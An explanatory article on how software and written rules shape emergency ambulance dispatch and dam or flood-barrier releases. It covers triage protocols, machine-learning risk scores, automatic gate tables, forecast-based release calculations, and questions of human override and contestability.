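# Algorithms in emergency dispatch and flood control: validation, human override and objections

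## What these systems decide and when a decision becomes binding

In emergency dispatch and flood control, software helps decide who gets help first and who carries a risk. Ambulance services use it to rank callers and suggest which vehicle to send to each. Water authorities use it to work out how much water a dam should release, or whether the gates across a tidal river should close. Some of this software learns from past data, but much of it applies rules that doctors or engineers wrote, in some cases decades ago. These written rules often determine the final decision to send a vehicle or move a gate.

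### The dispatch centre

An emergency call first reaches a call-taker, who follows a triage protocol, which is a fixed set of questions and rules that gives each call a priority. The questions include whether the patient is awake and breathing. A dispatcher, who in many centres is a different person, then assigns an ambulance, a fire engine or a police unit. Call-takers and dispatchers both use a computer-aided dispatch system, which lists open calls, tracks each vehicle's position and keeps a running record of each case.

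Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) describe one such centre in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*. They spent more than 50 hours among staff at Cwmbran in Wales, where nearly 2,000 emergency calls arrive on an average day. In one part of the room, a critical care clinician and an allocator work twelve-hour shifts, watching the whole national list of calls for the few patients who would gain from a team with intensive-care skills at the scene. They send such a team about 15 times a day. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call, whether or not a critical care team goes too.

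The pair first choose which calls on the list to open and read, then sift the opened cases further, and only then decide whether to send a team. New information can push a case back to an earlier stage. The pair had no algorithm to help them when the researchers observed them. The researchers were looking for a stage where one might help, and they settled on the first, the choice of which calls to open.

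The ranking would only change which call a clinician reads next, but a call that nobody opens gets no critical care team. If staff came to rely on the ranking, a low place on the list could deny a caller that team without anyone having decided to.

### The reservoir and the barrier

A flood-control reservoir has simpler parts. Rivers bring water in (the inflow), the dam holds some of it (the storage), gates let some of it out, and the channel downstream can carry only so much before it floods. Leaving aside evaporation and seepage, the bookkeeping for any period is

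storage at the end = storage at the start + inflow − release.

The operator controls only the last term, within the limits of the gates and the channel. A former reservoir manager, writing in The Conversation (2023), compares the reservoir to a bathtub with a partly blocked drain. If the reservoir fills, water runs over a spillway and around the dam, which protects the structure but can make the flood below much worse.

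To keep room for floods, operators follow a rule curve, the storage level that the reservoir should not exceed on each date. The level is low before the season of heavy rain and higher afterward. Operators still face a hard choice in a storm. Releasing water early makes room for what is coming but may add to flooding downstream now, while holding it back spares the people downstream now but leaves them exposed if a second storm follows. Reservoir managers call this trade-off hedging.

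A storm surge barrier is a row of movable gates across an estuary or harbour mouth, left open in ordinary weather so that tides and ships can pass. Its operators close it when the forecast sea level exceeds a set height. While it is shut, river water keeps filling the limited space behind it.

### From data to order

Getting from a measurement to a moving vehicle or gate takes five steps. Software turns data into a score or a forecast, then derives a recommendation, such as which crew to send or how far to open the middle gate. A person accepts the recommendation, or a time limit runs out without anyone objecting. An order then goes to the crew or the gate motor, and the vehicle or gate moves. The decision becomes binding when the recommendation becomes an order that moves a vehicle, a gate or, in some flood schemes, money.

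Most of the argument about these systems concerns the third step, where the default determines whether the software's output is binding. The same program can be used either way. It is advisory if a vehicle or gate moves only after a person approves, and its output is binding if the vehicle or gate moves unless a person stops it.

AngelTrack's *Dispatch Smarter, Respond Faster* advertises commercial dispatch software with three modes: traditional dispatch, self-dispatch by crews in the field, and unattended operation for overnight shifts. When a dispatcher is at the desk, the program's choice of unit is a suggestion, but in unattended operation it presumably goes straight to the crew, who would have to refuse it or wake somebody. This is a seller's account of its own product, not evidence of how services use the modes. Another vendor told the trade outlet EMS1 that software for planned patient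 transports does as much as possible for the dispatcher while leaving room to override, which assumes that a dispatcher is there.

Ross River Dam, above the Australian city of Townsville, is mainly for water supply and secondarily for flood control. Under Townsville City Council's *Ross River Dam 2025 Emergency Action Plan (EAP)* (2025), the duty officer who reaches the site in a flood switches every gate to automatic and leaves it there. The gates then open according to a table based on the lake level. They start to move at 38.65 metres above the survey datum, ten centimetres over the full mark, and are fully open at 43 metres. When the council adopted this table, it decided in advance how far the gates would open at each lake level, so nobody makes that decision during a flood. In January 2026, the council's notice *Radial gates to activate at Ross Dam upon reaching 100%* (2026) told residents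 that the gates would probably open by 0.25 metres in the next 12 to 24 hours.

The same gates have a manual mode, in which they do not move as the lake rises until someone works the controls. Only the incident coordinator may choose this mode, after taking engineering and flood advice. Staff may then use their judgement only to release more water than the table requires, for example by starting early. They must still open the gates at the levels in the table, and they may not hold water back to protect people downstream, because that would endanger the dam.

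An email from the 2019 flood, which the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet later released, shows how the default works under pressure. SunWater, which then operated the dam, warned officials that the lake stood at 42.71 metres and was rising fast. The gates were in automatic mode. At 42.75 metres the middle gate would open fully and raise the discharge from around 1,000 to around 1,300 cubic metres a second, which SunWater expected within one to two hours. Townsville's executives were meeting to discuss whether to change the strategy. If they had not reached a decision before the lake rose those four centimetres, the gate would have opened anyway.

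### Why a water control manual is already an algorithm

In the United States, a release table of this kind can carry the force of federal law. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the body in charge, owns and operates more than 700 dams, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. It also writes the flood rules for many dams owned by others. The rules for each dam go into a water control manual, the approved document that sets how staff must operate the dam, including during floods.

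Some of these rules stand in the Code of Federal Regulations, the published collection of US federal rules, and they read like a program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fort Cobb Dam and Reservoir, Pond (Cobb) Creek, Oklahoma*, which dates from 1961, the operator works as follows (levels in feet):

- Up to 1342.0, the top of the pool for water supply, there is no flood release.
- Between 1342.0 and 1354.8, release water as the Corps' District Engineer directs, but never so much that the river passes fixed marks at three gauges downstream. At the nearest gauge the mark is 13 feet, or 1,300 cubic feet per second.
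- Above 1354.8, release at the maximum possible rate.
- Once the lake has dropped back to 1354.8, release either the inflow or the most that the gauge limits permit, whichever is greater.

Most of that would be easy to program. It is harder to predict how much water other streams will add below the dam before the release gets there. The engineer has less discretion as the lake fills, which is when people downstream would most want someone to exercise it. In the middle band the engineer must reduce flood damage "as much as practicable", which requires judgement. Above the band the instruction is to open the gates, although the District Engineer may modify it temporarily in a flood, and the safety of the dam comes before everything else.

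Rule curves can have the same standing. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Hetch Hetchy, Cherry Valley, and Don Pedro Dams and Reservoirs* requires two irrigation districts to keep flood space free at Don Pedro in California according to a numbered diagram, originally dated 4 April 1956. A revision takes effect only after the Chief of Engineers and the presidents of both districts approve it. The districts must release any floodwater in the reserved space as fast as they can without raising the Tuolumne River's flow below LaGrange Dam above 7,000 cubic feet per second in a rain flood, or 9,000 at other times.

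Section 7 of the Flood Control Act of 1944 gave the Secretary of War (now the Secretary of the Army) the duty to prescribe how reservoirs built with federal flood-control or navigation money use that storage, and required operators to comply. Under the rule that applies section 7 to dams the Corps doesn't own (reproduced on FindLaw), representatives of the Corps, the owner and the operating agency sign the release diagram. If they can't agree on a plan, the Corps' version governs until they do. An owner who wants to depart from the plan must first get a temporary deviation, which is official permission to do so for a limited time. In an emergency that threatens the dam or poses another serious hazard, the owner may act first but must report at once, confirm in writing the same day, and get approval to continue. An owner who refuses to comply receives a letter stating that it is in violation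 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Corps may take further measures.

At the Corps' own dams, division commanders approve the manuals, and an agency regulation makes them binding on staff.

Even if a newer forecasting model is better, its output at one of these dams remains advice until the manual or an approved deviation makes it part of the rule. The model may still inform many decisions within the rule, since a manual often fixes a target and leaves the operator to work out how to meet it.

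### Many small decisions, a few large ones

Emergency dispatch and flood control both allocate limited resources. A critical care team on its way to one patient can't treat another, and flood storage that today's storm has filled can't hold water from tomorrow's. A choice that helps some people may put others at risk, and those others may never learn that there was a choice. For example, a caller who waits longer because the last free vehicle has gone elsewhere has no obvious way to find out why.

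The two fields differ mainly in how many decisions they involve. Wales has fifteen critical care dispatches a day, or about 5,500 a year, out of roughly 700,000 calls. With that many cases, a service can count errors. It can also run a randomised trial, showing staff a new tool's advice on a random half of the calls and comparing what happens to patients in each half.

The ten largest Ross River floods that the council lists since the dam's upgrade, from 2008 to 2025, had peak discharges ranging from 1,877 down to 20 cubic metres a second. The second largest, in February 2025, reached 637. Only the two largest rose above 40.75 metres, the level at which minor flooding of mapped zones downstream is first expected under the current plan. Two cases in seventeen years are too few for statistics, and no operator could choose gate settings at random with a city downstream.

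Analysts therefore use models. Caddis (2019), in *Independent Review of Ross River Flooding, February 2019*, simulated the flood under four conditions: as operators handled it, with no dam, with the dam run by its standard procedures, and with an earlier release. These simulations are the closest available substitute for a control group in a flood, and they depend on how well the model reproduces the river.

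A water release is also harder to reverse than a dispatch. A dispatcher can turn a crew round by radio and lose only some minutes, but water that has passed the gate can't be recalled and keeps travelling downstream for hours or days. As the former manager in The Conversation points out, an operator who cuts the flow too late may miss the chance to help the towns below. One who releases water early for a storm expected above the dam may see the rain fall below it instead, adding to the release. Operators of many US reservoirs avoid that second mistake by acting only on "water on the ground", meaning rain that has already fallen, so they respond more slowly.

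### Assurance, override and contestability

Assurance is the evidence and review that justify relying on such a system, before and during use. For example, managers of Lake Mendocino in northern California wanted to try forecast-informed reservoir operations, which means setting releases by forecasts as well as by date and present storage. Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* that a first assessment concluded that rainfall forecasts there were good enough for the purpose. A second examined four instances of real use and reported better flood management as well as more water; storage was 19 percent higher after one winter. The gain in storage is well supported in these instances, but they are weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a great flood.

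An override is a human decision to depart from what the system recommends or is about to do. In the 2019 flood, according to Caddis, operators switched the Ross River gates from automatic to manual four times, at the council's direction, to reduce the risk to people downstream. A second email in the files of the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet explains one decision to operate the gates by hand. The forecast for 3 February appears to have given a one-in-four chance of a flow of at least 716 cubic metres a second and a one-in-ten chance of a flow above 1,877, which would have meant a mass evacuation. The council chose to set all the gates at 2.75 metres and release 706, just under the one-in-four figure, hoping to make the extreme case less severe. Late on 3 February the dam was releasing 1,888, above the one-in-ten figure. Natural Hazards Research Australia lists among its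 inquiry records a recommendation that the next review of the dam's plan consider the effects of running the gates outside automatic mode.

Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed or compensated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Water control management* provides limited contestability at the Corps' dams. Before the Corps adopts or changes a water control plan, it must hold a public meeting and publish its proposal at least 30 days ahead, with the technical grounds, the expected monetary and other effects, and a comparison with the alternatives. It may prepare the manual only after these steps. Residents get information and a hearing but no veto, and the Corps need not hold a meeting for a revision that leaves the plan unchanged. Residents can object to a plan years before it affects them, but during a flood the regulation gives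 them only public notice that releases are about to change.

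## How a call becomes an ambulance dispatch

An emergency call becomes an ambulance dispatch in five steps. A call-taker questions the caller, and written rules turn the answers into a priority. If there are more patients than free ambulances, somebody ranks the patients who have to wait. A dispatcher then chooses a vehicle and gives the order, which makes the decision binding. The process is mostly rule-based until the priority is set, and people make most of the decisions after that, although software has begun to help with the ranking.

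### Questions and priorities

*Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes two types of triage protocol. In scripted systems, which began in North America, the call-taker reads out fixed questions and the answers lead to a priority. In criteria-based systems, which Nordic and other European countries use, the call-taker collects signs and symptoms and uses guidelines to match them to a response.

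Ambulance call-takers in Wales use a scripted system, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System. The call-taker first chooses one of 36 protocols for different kinds of incident. Each protocol has its own questions in a set order, and the answers produce a code of five or six characters that describes the incident. There are many thousands of codes, and local policy assigns each to one of five main priorities, from Red1 down to Green3. A service could therefore change the priority of a whole class of patients without changing the questions.

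The choice of protocol determines what the call-taker asks next. Wilson and colleagues, who observed the critical care dispatchers at Cwmbran, give the example of a person who has fallen and is lying under a heavy object or an animal. The crushing may well be the greater danger, but if the caller mentions the fall first, the call-taker may open the protocol for falls, whose questions are only about the fall. The resulting code may record a drop from a small height and leave out the crushing, even though the caller answered truthfully and the call-taker followed the rules.

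Singapore's ambulance service wrote its own 30 protocols, which resemble the criteria-based kind. In a case of alcohol intoxication described by Wang and colleagues, the call-taker asks four general questions and then three from the poisoning protocol, which covers what the patient took and whether they are alert and breathing normally. The answers make the case a P3, a minor emergency. A call reporting abnormal breathing, chest pain, reduced consciousness or heavy bleeding automatically gets P1+, the highest priority. For these calls the service also sends a fire bike, which gets through traffic faster than an ambulance.

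Rules like these lean toward sending too much help, because missing an emergency does more harm than a wasted trip. Wang and colleagues compared the call centre's priorities with those paramedics assigned after examining the patient, in more than 300,000 cases from 2018 to 2020. The call centre's priority was too high in about 47 percent of cases (over-triage) and too low in about 6 percent (under-triage). Call centre staff have one minute to decide. Over-triage strains a service with 84 ambulances and more than 190,000 calls a year.

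The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the same answers. Such a model weights both kinds of error equally by default, so they gave critical cases extra weight and adjusted it until the model under-triaged about as often as the staff did. On cases held back for testing, over-triage fell from 45.7 to 31.1 percent, but under-triage rose from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. In a thousand calls, 146 fewer patients would get a priority that was too high, and 14 more would get one that was too low. Whether this is a good trade depends on how ill those 14 are, which the rates don't show. The paramedics' verdict is also an imperfect standard, since a patient's condition may change between the call and the crew's arrival.

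### Ranking the patients who wait

Priority levels divide patients into a few groups. When two patients in the same group are waiting for one ambulance, the dispatcher needs another way to choose between them.

Two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, have tried machine learning in ambulance dispatch. Nurses answer the emergency calls and follow a rule-based system. They check for cardiac arrest, respiratory arrest and unconsciousness, then record the main complaint. Each complaint has its own questions, and the answers either set the priority or lead to another complaint. Patients with priority 1A or 1B get an ambulance with lights and sirens. Those with 2A or 2B get one without, and the remaining callers get a referral to other care. The regions have about half a million people and run 32 ambulances at the busiest hours. Dispatchers usually hold one ambulance back for the next priority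 1 call, so the queue is mainly priority 2 patients.

The rules do little to separate the patients in that queue. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, followed 38,203 patients in Uppsala from the call to the hospital. About 16 percent of the 1A patients went into intensive care or died in hospital, so the highest priority did pick out many of the sickest. But the figures for 2A and 2B were nearly the same, at 4.7 and 4.4 percent. About half of the patients at each priority were admitted. The rules are meant to show how fast help must come, not who will need a bed, so these results are not quite a failure. Still, a dispatcher with several priority 2 patients learns little from the labels.

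*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the score that the two regions tried. The score uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a few tests, such as whether they are over a certain age, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The method handles missing answers well, which matters because a nurse asks each patient only a small fraction of the possible questions.

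The model has 2,367 input variables. Of these, 861 are specific answers to questions in the nurses' system. Another 1,432 are words and two-word phrases from the notes staff type during the call, including only those that occur more than 500 times in the records. The remaining 74 cover the type of call, the patient's age and gender, the location and the time.

Most of the variables therefore come from free text, and a study from Nanning in China suggests why that might help. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (2026) trained models on calls from 2021 to 2024 and tested them on 10,191 calls from 2025. The test measured how often a model ranked a patient who had a critical outcome above one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A model with structured fields such as age, sex and time of call scored 0.681, and adding the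 call-takers' notes raised this to 0.808. The Swedish nurses record far more structured answers than the Nanning model used, so their notes may add less. The Nanning models have only been run on past records.

The Swedish model uses these inputs to make four predictions. It estimates the probability that the crew will find something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness on arrival, and the probability that they will drive to hospital with lights and sirens. It also estimates the probability that the crew will intervene, for example by giving medication or oxygen or by alerting the hospital, and the probability that the patient will be admitted within 72 hours or die within 30 days. The score combines the four predictions with weights of 4:2:1:1.

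The table applies those weights to two invented patients.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal findings on arrival | 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Transport with lights and sirens | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Intervention by the crew | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Admission or death | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Score (weighted sum divided by 8) | | 1.6/8 = 0.20 | 1.9/8 = 0.24 |

Patient B goes first, although A is likelier to get treatment from the crew and likelier to be admitted or die.

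### What the weights decide

With equal weights, A would come first instead, scoring 0.31 to B's 0.26. If only the weight on abnormal findings changed, B would come first whenever that weight was above 2. The model's predictions about the two patients are the same whatever the weights, so a more accurate model would not settle which of them should get the ambulance.

Spangler and colleagues chose 4:2:1:1 so that the score would behave much like the National Early Warning Score, which clinicians calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. The weights reflect a value judgement that the ambulance should go first to the person whose body is already showing signs of trouble. This is reasonable, because a person who is struggling to breathe may be less able to wait half an hour than one who needs a hospital bed that night. But it puts patients at a disadvantage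 when their danger doesn't show in their vital signs, and a stroke can leave most of those normal. The weights also treat a death within 30 days and an ordinary admission as the same event, which gets one eighth of the total weight.

The 2019 version of the score weighted different outcomes equally because, Spangler and colleagues wrote, their relative importance "is not known". Equal weighting is also a judgement. That version put the predictions on the same scale before averaging them, so that a common outcome such as admission would not outweigh a rare one such as death within two days. The invented example uses raw probabilities for simplicity, and rescaling them could change the order again.

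Some of the outcomes, such as a crew's use of sirens or a hospital's decision to admit, record what staff did rather than how ill the patient was. If staff tend to take one group of patients less seriously, the model will learn to predict less need in that group. The 2019 paper argues that the same bias is unlikely to run through several different outcomes, so combining them dilutes it. Combining them reduces the effect of a single ward's quirks but does little about a prejudice that crews and hospitals share. The later study offers some reassurance, since it found that age and sex added nothing to the score when predicting patients' vital signs.

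### Which vehicle to send

The dispatcher must still choose an ambulance for the patient at the head of the queue. Wang and colleagues call sending the nearest free ambulance the traditional approach and cite earlier research that found it far from optimal. The nearest ambulance may be the only one left in its district, and if it leaves, the next caller there has to wait for one from further away.

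A simple formula puts a number on that loss. Suppose a district has demand d, measured in calls or in residents, and k ambulances that can reach it in time. Each is busy for a fraction q of the time. If they are busy independently of one another, the probability that all k are busy at once is q^k, and the expected coverage is

d(1 − q^k).

If d = 10 and q = 0.4, a district with one ambulance has an expected coverage of 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 and a district with none has zero, so taking the only ambulance reduces covered demand by 6.0 units. With three ambulances the coverage is 10 × (1 − 0.064) = 9.36, and with two it is 8.40, so taking one of three reduces it by only 0.96.

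If the nearest ambulance is the only one in its district and another, two minutes further away, is one of three, sending the second keeps about five more units of demand covered but makes the current patient wait two minutes longer. Few dispatchers would accept that delay for a cardiac arrest, but it may be sensible for a priority 2B patient. The formula doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in coverage. Whoever sets that limit decides how much longer the current patient should wait for the sake of people who haven't called yet. The Swedish practice of holding an ambulance back for priority 1 calls makes the same trade-off more crudely, since a low-priority patient may wait while a vehicle stands idle.

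The assumption of independence fails when ambulances become busy together, as in a storm or a major accident. Hospital queues have the same effect. Wilson and colleagues describe crews in England and Wales who can't hand over their patients because emergency departments are full. This can also delay critical care teams, which may have to stay at the scene after finishing treatment because no ordinary ambulance has arrived to relieve them.

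Suppose that half of all days are calm, with each ambulance busy 10 percent of the time, and half are bad, with each busy 70 percent of the time. The average is still 0.4, but the probability that all three are busy is (0.001 + 0.343)/2 = 0.172, nearly three times the formula's 0.064, and coverage falls from 9.36 to 8.28. Taking one of the three ambulances lowers coverage by 0.09 on a calm day and 1.47 on a bad one. A dispatcher who relied on the average would hold back ambulances too much on calm days and too little on bad ones. Software could reduce the error by using the current value of q, though q will also rise for the remaining ambulances because they have to take over the missing one's calls.

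The formula also treats vehicles as interchangeable, which they often aren't. The critical care service in Wales has four aircraft, only one of which is equipped for night flying, and its road vehicles can't carry patients. The dispatch desk decides whether to send a team. The team's leader and the pilot then decide whether to fly or drive, and the pilot makes the final decision about the weather.

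A newer version of the problem is whether to send a drone with a defibrillator as well as an ambulance. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a model that predicts the ambulance's response time to help with this choice. Using past data, its developers estimated that it could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30 percent fewer drone flights.

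### The dispatcher's order

In the Swedish regions, the dispatcher still decides the order in which patients get an ambulance. When an ambulance becomes free and several priority 2 patients are waiting, the dispatcher ticks their names on the screen and presses a button. A mark appears beside the patient with the highest score. The mark is red if the model's confidence in the comparison is fairly high and orange if it is lower, and the dispatcher can click for more detail. The dispatcher then talks to the nurses who took the calls and sends the ambulance to whichever patient seems to need it most. In a randomised trial, this tool made dispatchers modestly more likely to choose the sicker patient.

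Dispatchers also decided when not to use the score. Under the trial's rules, they did not use it to compare patients who had called more than 30 minutes apart, or when the patients' locations affected the choice of ambulance. They also excluded cases where one patient was, for example, lying outdoors in the cold or already with a health worker. The model therefore ranked patients only on medical risk, and people considered what was fair to those who had waited longest.

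Wilson and colleagues want software at the Welsh critical care desk to help only with choosing which calls to open, by adding a simple score to the existing call list.

Part of the case for this is practical. The list holds about 100 calls on a quiet day and 250 on a busy one, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. The two staff exchange information with each other or with people outside the desk about every two minutes. When both are busy with other work, the list can go unchecked for a few minutes to more than half an hour. It already contains the data needed to rank the calls. A clinician could also check a few disagreements with the software on each shift, which would provide regular feedback. Similar checks on decisions to send a team would take too long.

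An earlier attempt to shorten the list let call-takers flag calls that might interest the critical care team, but they flagged many that didn't need the team and missed many that did. Staff had one more thing to check and saw no benefit, so the service removed the flags.

Staff were reluctant to let software propose the dispatches themselves. By the time clinicians send a team, they have usually listened to the call or spoken to somebody at the scene. They may have asked how far the cyclist landed from the van, or whether the baby crying in the background is the one who was choking. They also know things that aren't in any database, such as which team has had equipment trouble that shift. A list of proposed dispatches would come without any of this information. To judge an entry properly, clinicians would have to open the call and review the evidence, which is the work the list was meant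 to save them.

Staff who don't have time to check the software's list can only accept it or ignore it. Accepting it unchecked would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. A person would still approve every dispatch, but the approval would mean little. Staff told the researchers that oversight would be meaningful only if they had reviewed the detailed call information themselves. At a minimum, they would want to see the software's reasons and evidence, including who at the scene had supplied the evidence.

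Such software would also be hard to train well. The desk sends few teams, so there are few examples to learn from, and the records don't reliably show which choices were right. If a patient dies before the team can treat them, the record shows no critical care intervention, just as it does for a patient who never needed one. Patients who needed a team and didn't get one are even harder to identify.

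The study is a limited guide to design. It covers a single desk, with 22 hours of structured observation after the earlier immersion, and staff gave opinions about software they had never used. For instance, they expected an algorithm's explanations to be wordy and hard to question, but a current language model might do better than they imagined. Even so, better explanations would not supply facts that only the staff know.

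### Software that listens and talks

Speech and language tools could change the questioning itself. They differ greatly in how close they have come to real callers.

Tools that alert the dispatcher when a caller's words suggest a cardiac arrest have been used on live calls. Lee and colleagues report two evaluations of such a system after it went into use, both published by 2023. In one, the software recognised 86 percent of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds into the call, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, it recognised a similar share, but only 17 percent of its alerts were correct. It tended to miss arrests when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally, or struggled with the language. Human dispatchers would probably find those calls difficult too. A randomised trial found no significant improvement in how often dispatchers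 recognised an arrest when they had the alerts.

There is much less published evidence so far on large language models. Only two of the 18 studies in the review used one as the main model, and neither involved real callers. The review excluded preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed relevant work, and dispatch centres may be using products that nobody has studied.

One study gave written scenarios to paramedics and to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked which ambulance request should come first. The model agreed with the paramedics in 76.5 percent of cases overall, and in 93.8 percent of cases where the paramedics were unanimous.

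The other, *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4o play both the caller and the dispatcher. It used scenarios written from 50 hospital records and gave each patient two kinds of caller, such as a relative or a bystander, for a total of 100 calls. At each turn, the software updates a summary of the call, assigns the call to one of 32 complaints, and retrieves the written instructions for that complaint. The simulated dispatcher then asks one question or gives one instruction. If the caller has said too little to identify the complaint, the software must record a lack of information instead of guessing. It is not allowed to offer a diagnosis.

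Four physicians rated the results. The simulated dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94 percent of calls and gave the caller advice in 91 percent. Li and colleagues also report quicker replies in life-threatening cases, at 1.8 seconds a turn, but they calculated this from the number of utterances, so it doesn't measure how fast the software would run in a dispatch centre. They present the system as a way to test protocols, not as a replacement for dispatchers. It seems well suited to that, since a service could try a new set of questions on it without risk to anyone. However, it is a weak test of the simulated dispatcher's skill, because the same model produces both sides of the conversation and there may be fewer misunderstandings than with a frightened caller.

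Speech recognition errors are a further obstacle, because a language model has only the transcript to work with. Lee and colleagues describe a set of simulated emergency calls in French, on which Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 35.8 percent. A recogniser with extra training on calls of this kind had a rate of 16.1 percent. Real calls are likely to be harder to transcribe because of noise and panic.

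The most recent of these systems leaves less of the decision to the language model. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, used the short intake notes from which nurses decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. Language models asked to make this decision directly sent too many people to urgent care, with over-triage of up to 50 percent on one subset of the notes. The researchers then had a model choose the relevant guideline from the commercial set nurses use and work through its questions. Over-triage on that subset fell to at most 2 percent, and under-triage stayed low.

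In this design the written rule still determines the outcome, and a reviewer can check which guideline the model chose and how it answered each question. But the model worked from answers that someone had already collected from the patient and written down. On a live call the software would also have to question the caller, and it would run the same risk as the Welsh call-taker who hears about the fall before the crush.

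## How a forecast becomes a water release or a barrier closure

A dam operator has to choose how much water to release before knowing how much will flow in. The next storage is S + Q − R, where S is the present storage, measured by gauges, Q is the inflow, which has to be forecast, and R is the release the operator chooses. Methods of running a dam differ mainly in how they deal with the inflow.

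### The fixed curve

A rule curve sets a target lake level for each date and does not use forecast inflow. If the lake is above today's target, the operator releases the excess as fast as the gates and the river downstream allow. Otherwise the operator releases only what water users and fish need.

Lake Mendocino, about 110 miles north of San Francisco, ran on such a rule for some sixty years. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) gives the winter curve as 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The curve rises from 1 March, reaching 111,000 acre-feet by 10 May, and operators lower the lake again each October. Water starts to run over the spillway at 116,500 acre-feet. The Corps of Engineers decides on releases when the lake is above the curve, and Sonoma Water, the regional water agency,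 does so when the lake is at or below it.

The curve is the same whether January is wet or dry. *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, by Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, compares two years with about the same total rainfall. The lake had enough water in 2012 but ran short in 2013, after operators released December's floodwater to lower the lake to the curve and little rain followed. A forecast of dry weather would have been a reason to keep that water, but the rule did not let operators act on forecasts.

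Federal policy gave dam operators little discretion. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) quotes a sentence that the Corps added to its regulations in 2016. Under that sentence, operators may use forecasts for planning, but they are to follow the dam's operating plan as far as practicable, based on observed conditions.

### From an ensemble to a release

In 2015, Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, built a first version of a method for using forecasts to decide water releases from Lake Mendocino as a personal research project, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi‐Purpose Reservoir* (2020). CW3E is a research centre for western weather at the University of California San Diego.

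The method starts with an ensemble forecast from the National Weather Service, a set of several dozen possible inflows for the next 15 days. Human forecasters supply the rainfall forecast for the first three days, choosing among weather models and correcting their output with local knowledge. A global weather model supplies the forecast for the other twelve. Software then turns these forecasts into many versions of the coming weather, which vary more at lead times where past forecasts have been less accurate. Where forecasts have no skill, the versions resemble the historical record.

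The release calculation then goes as follows:

1. For each member of the ensemble, work out how storage would change over the 15 days if the dam released nothing.
2. At each time step, find the share of members in which storage exceeds a threshold. At Lake Mendocino the threshold is 111,000 acre-feet, the summer limit.
3. Compare that share with the risk tolerance for that lead time.
4. Where the share is too high, find the release that brings it down to the tolerance.
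5. Reduce the release if it exceeds what the outlets can pass, changes the flow too suddenly, or would add to flooding downstream.

Suppose that storage is 80, the threshold is 100, and the ensemble has ten equally likely inflows over the next three days: 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 27 and 35. With no release, the three largest inflows would raise storage to 102, 107 and 115, so 30 percent of ensemble members exceed the threshold. A tolerance of 10 percent allows only one member to exceed it. A release of 7 is therefore needed to lower the second-highest storage from 107 to 100.

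If the inflow proves to be 10, the precaution leaves storage at 83 instead of 90, a loss of 7 units of water. The table shows how other tolerances would change the result.

| Tolerance | Release | Final storage if inflow is 10 | Excess over the threshold if inflow is 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 90 | 15 |
| 20% | 2 | 88 | 13 |
| 10% | 7 | 83 | 8 |
| 0% | 15 | 75 | 0 |

With a release of 7, the operator will usually turn out to have been too cautious, because seven of the ten inflows would have stayed below the threshold anyway. A later storm may replace the lost water, but in a dry year the shortage can last until the next winter.

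The calculation also does not account for how far a member exceeds the threshold. If the largest inflow were 60 instead of 35, a 10 percent tolerance would still require a release of only 7, even though storage would end 33 units too high if that inflow occurred.

In practice, the share of forecast members allowed to exceed the threshold varies with lead time. *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version in which no member may exceed the threshold during the first few days, and the permitted share then rises by a fixed amount each day. This makes sense because operators have to act now on a storm due tomorrow, whereas a storm predicted for day twelve may disappear from the forecast by next week.

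The required release can differ by lead time. Delaney and colleagues' software calculates a release schedule for each forecast member whose predicted storage must be reduced, and adopts the schedule with the largest first-day release. It repeats the calculation the next day with a new forecast. In the example, an operator who spread the 7 units evenly would release about 2.3 on the first day. If the second day's forecast no longer included the storm, the other 4.7 could stay in the lake.

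### Who sets the tolerance

The right tolerance depends on how much one minds each kind of error, so the forecast doesn't determine it. If operators release water they later need, the loss hurts the towns and farms that draw on the river, and the salmon and trout that need cool water in late summer. If they release too little, people downstream may be flooded, starting with those around the small city of Hopland.

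The agencies at Lake Mendocino have different stakes in this choice. Sonoma Water designed the method and has to supply its customers in a dry year, while the Corps is responsible for flood control. The project's oversight committee consisted of university scientists and officials from water, weather, fisheries and engineering agencies. It consulted local groups but had no seat reserved for the people of Hopland.

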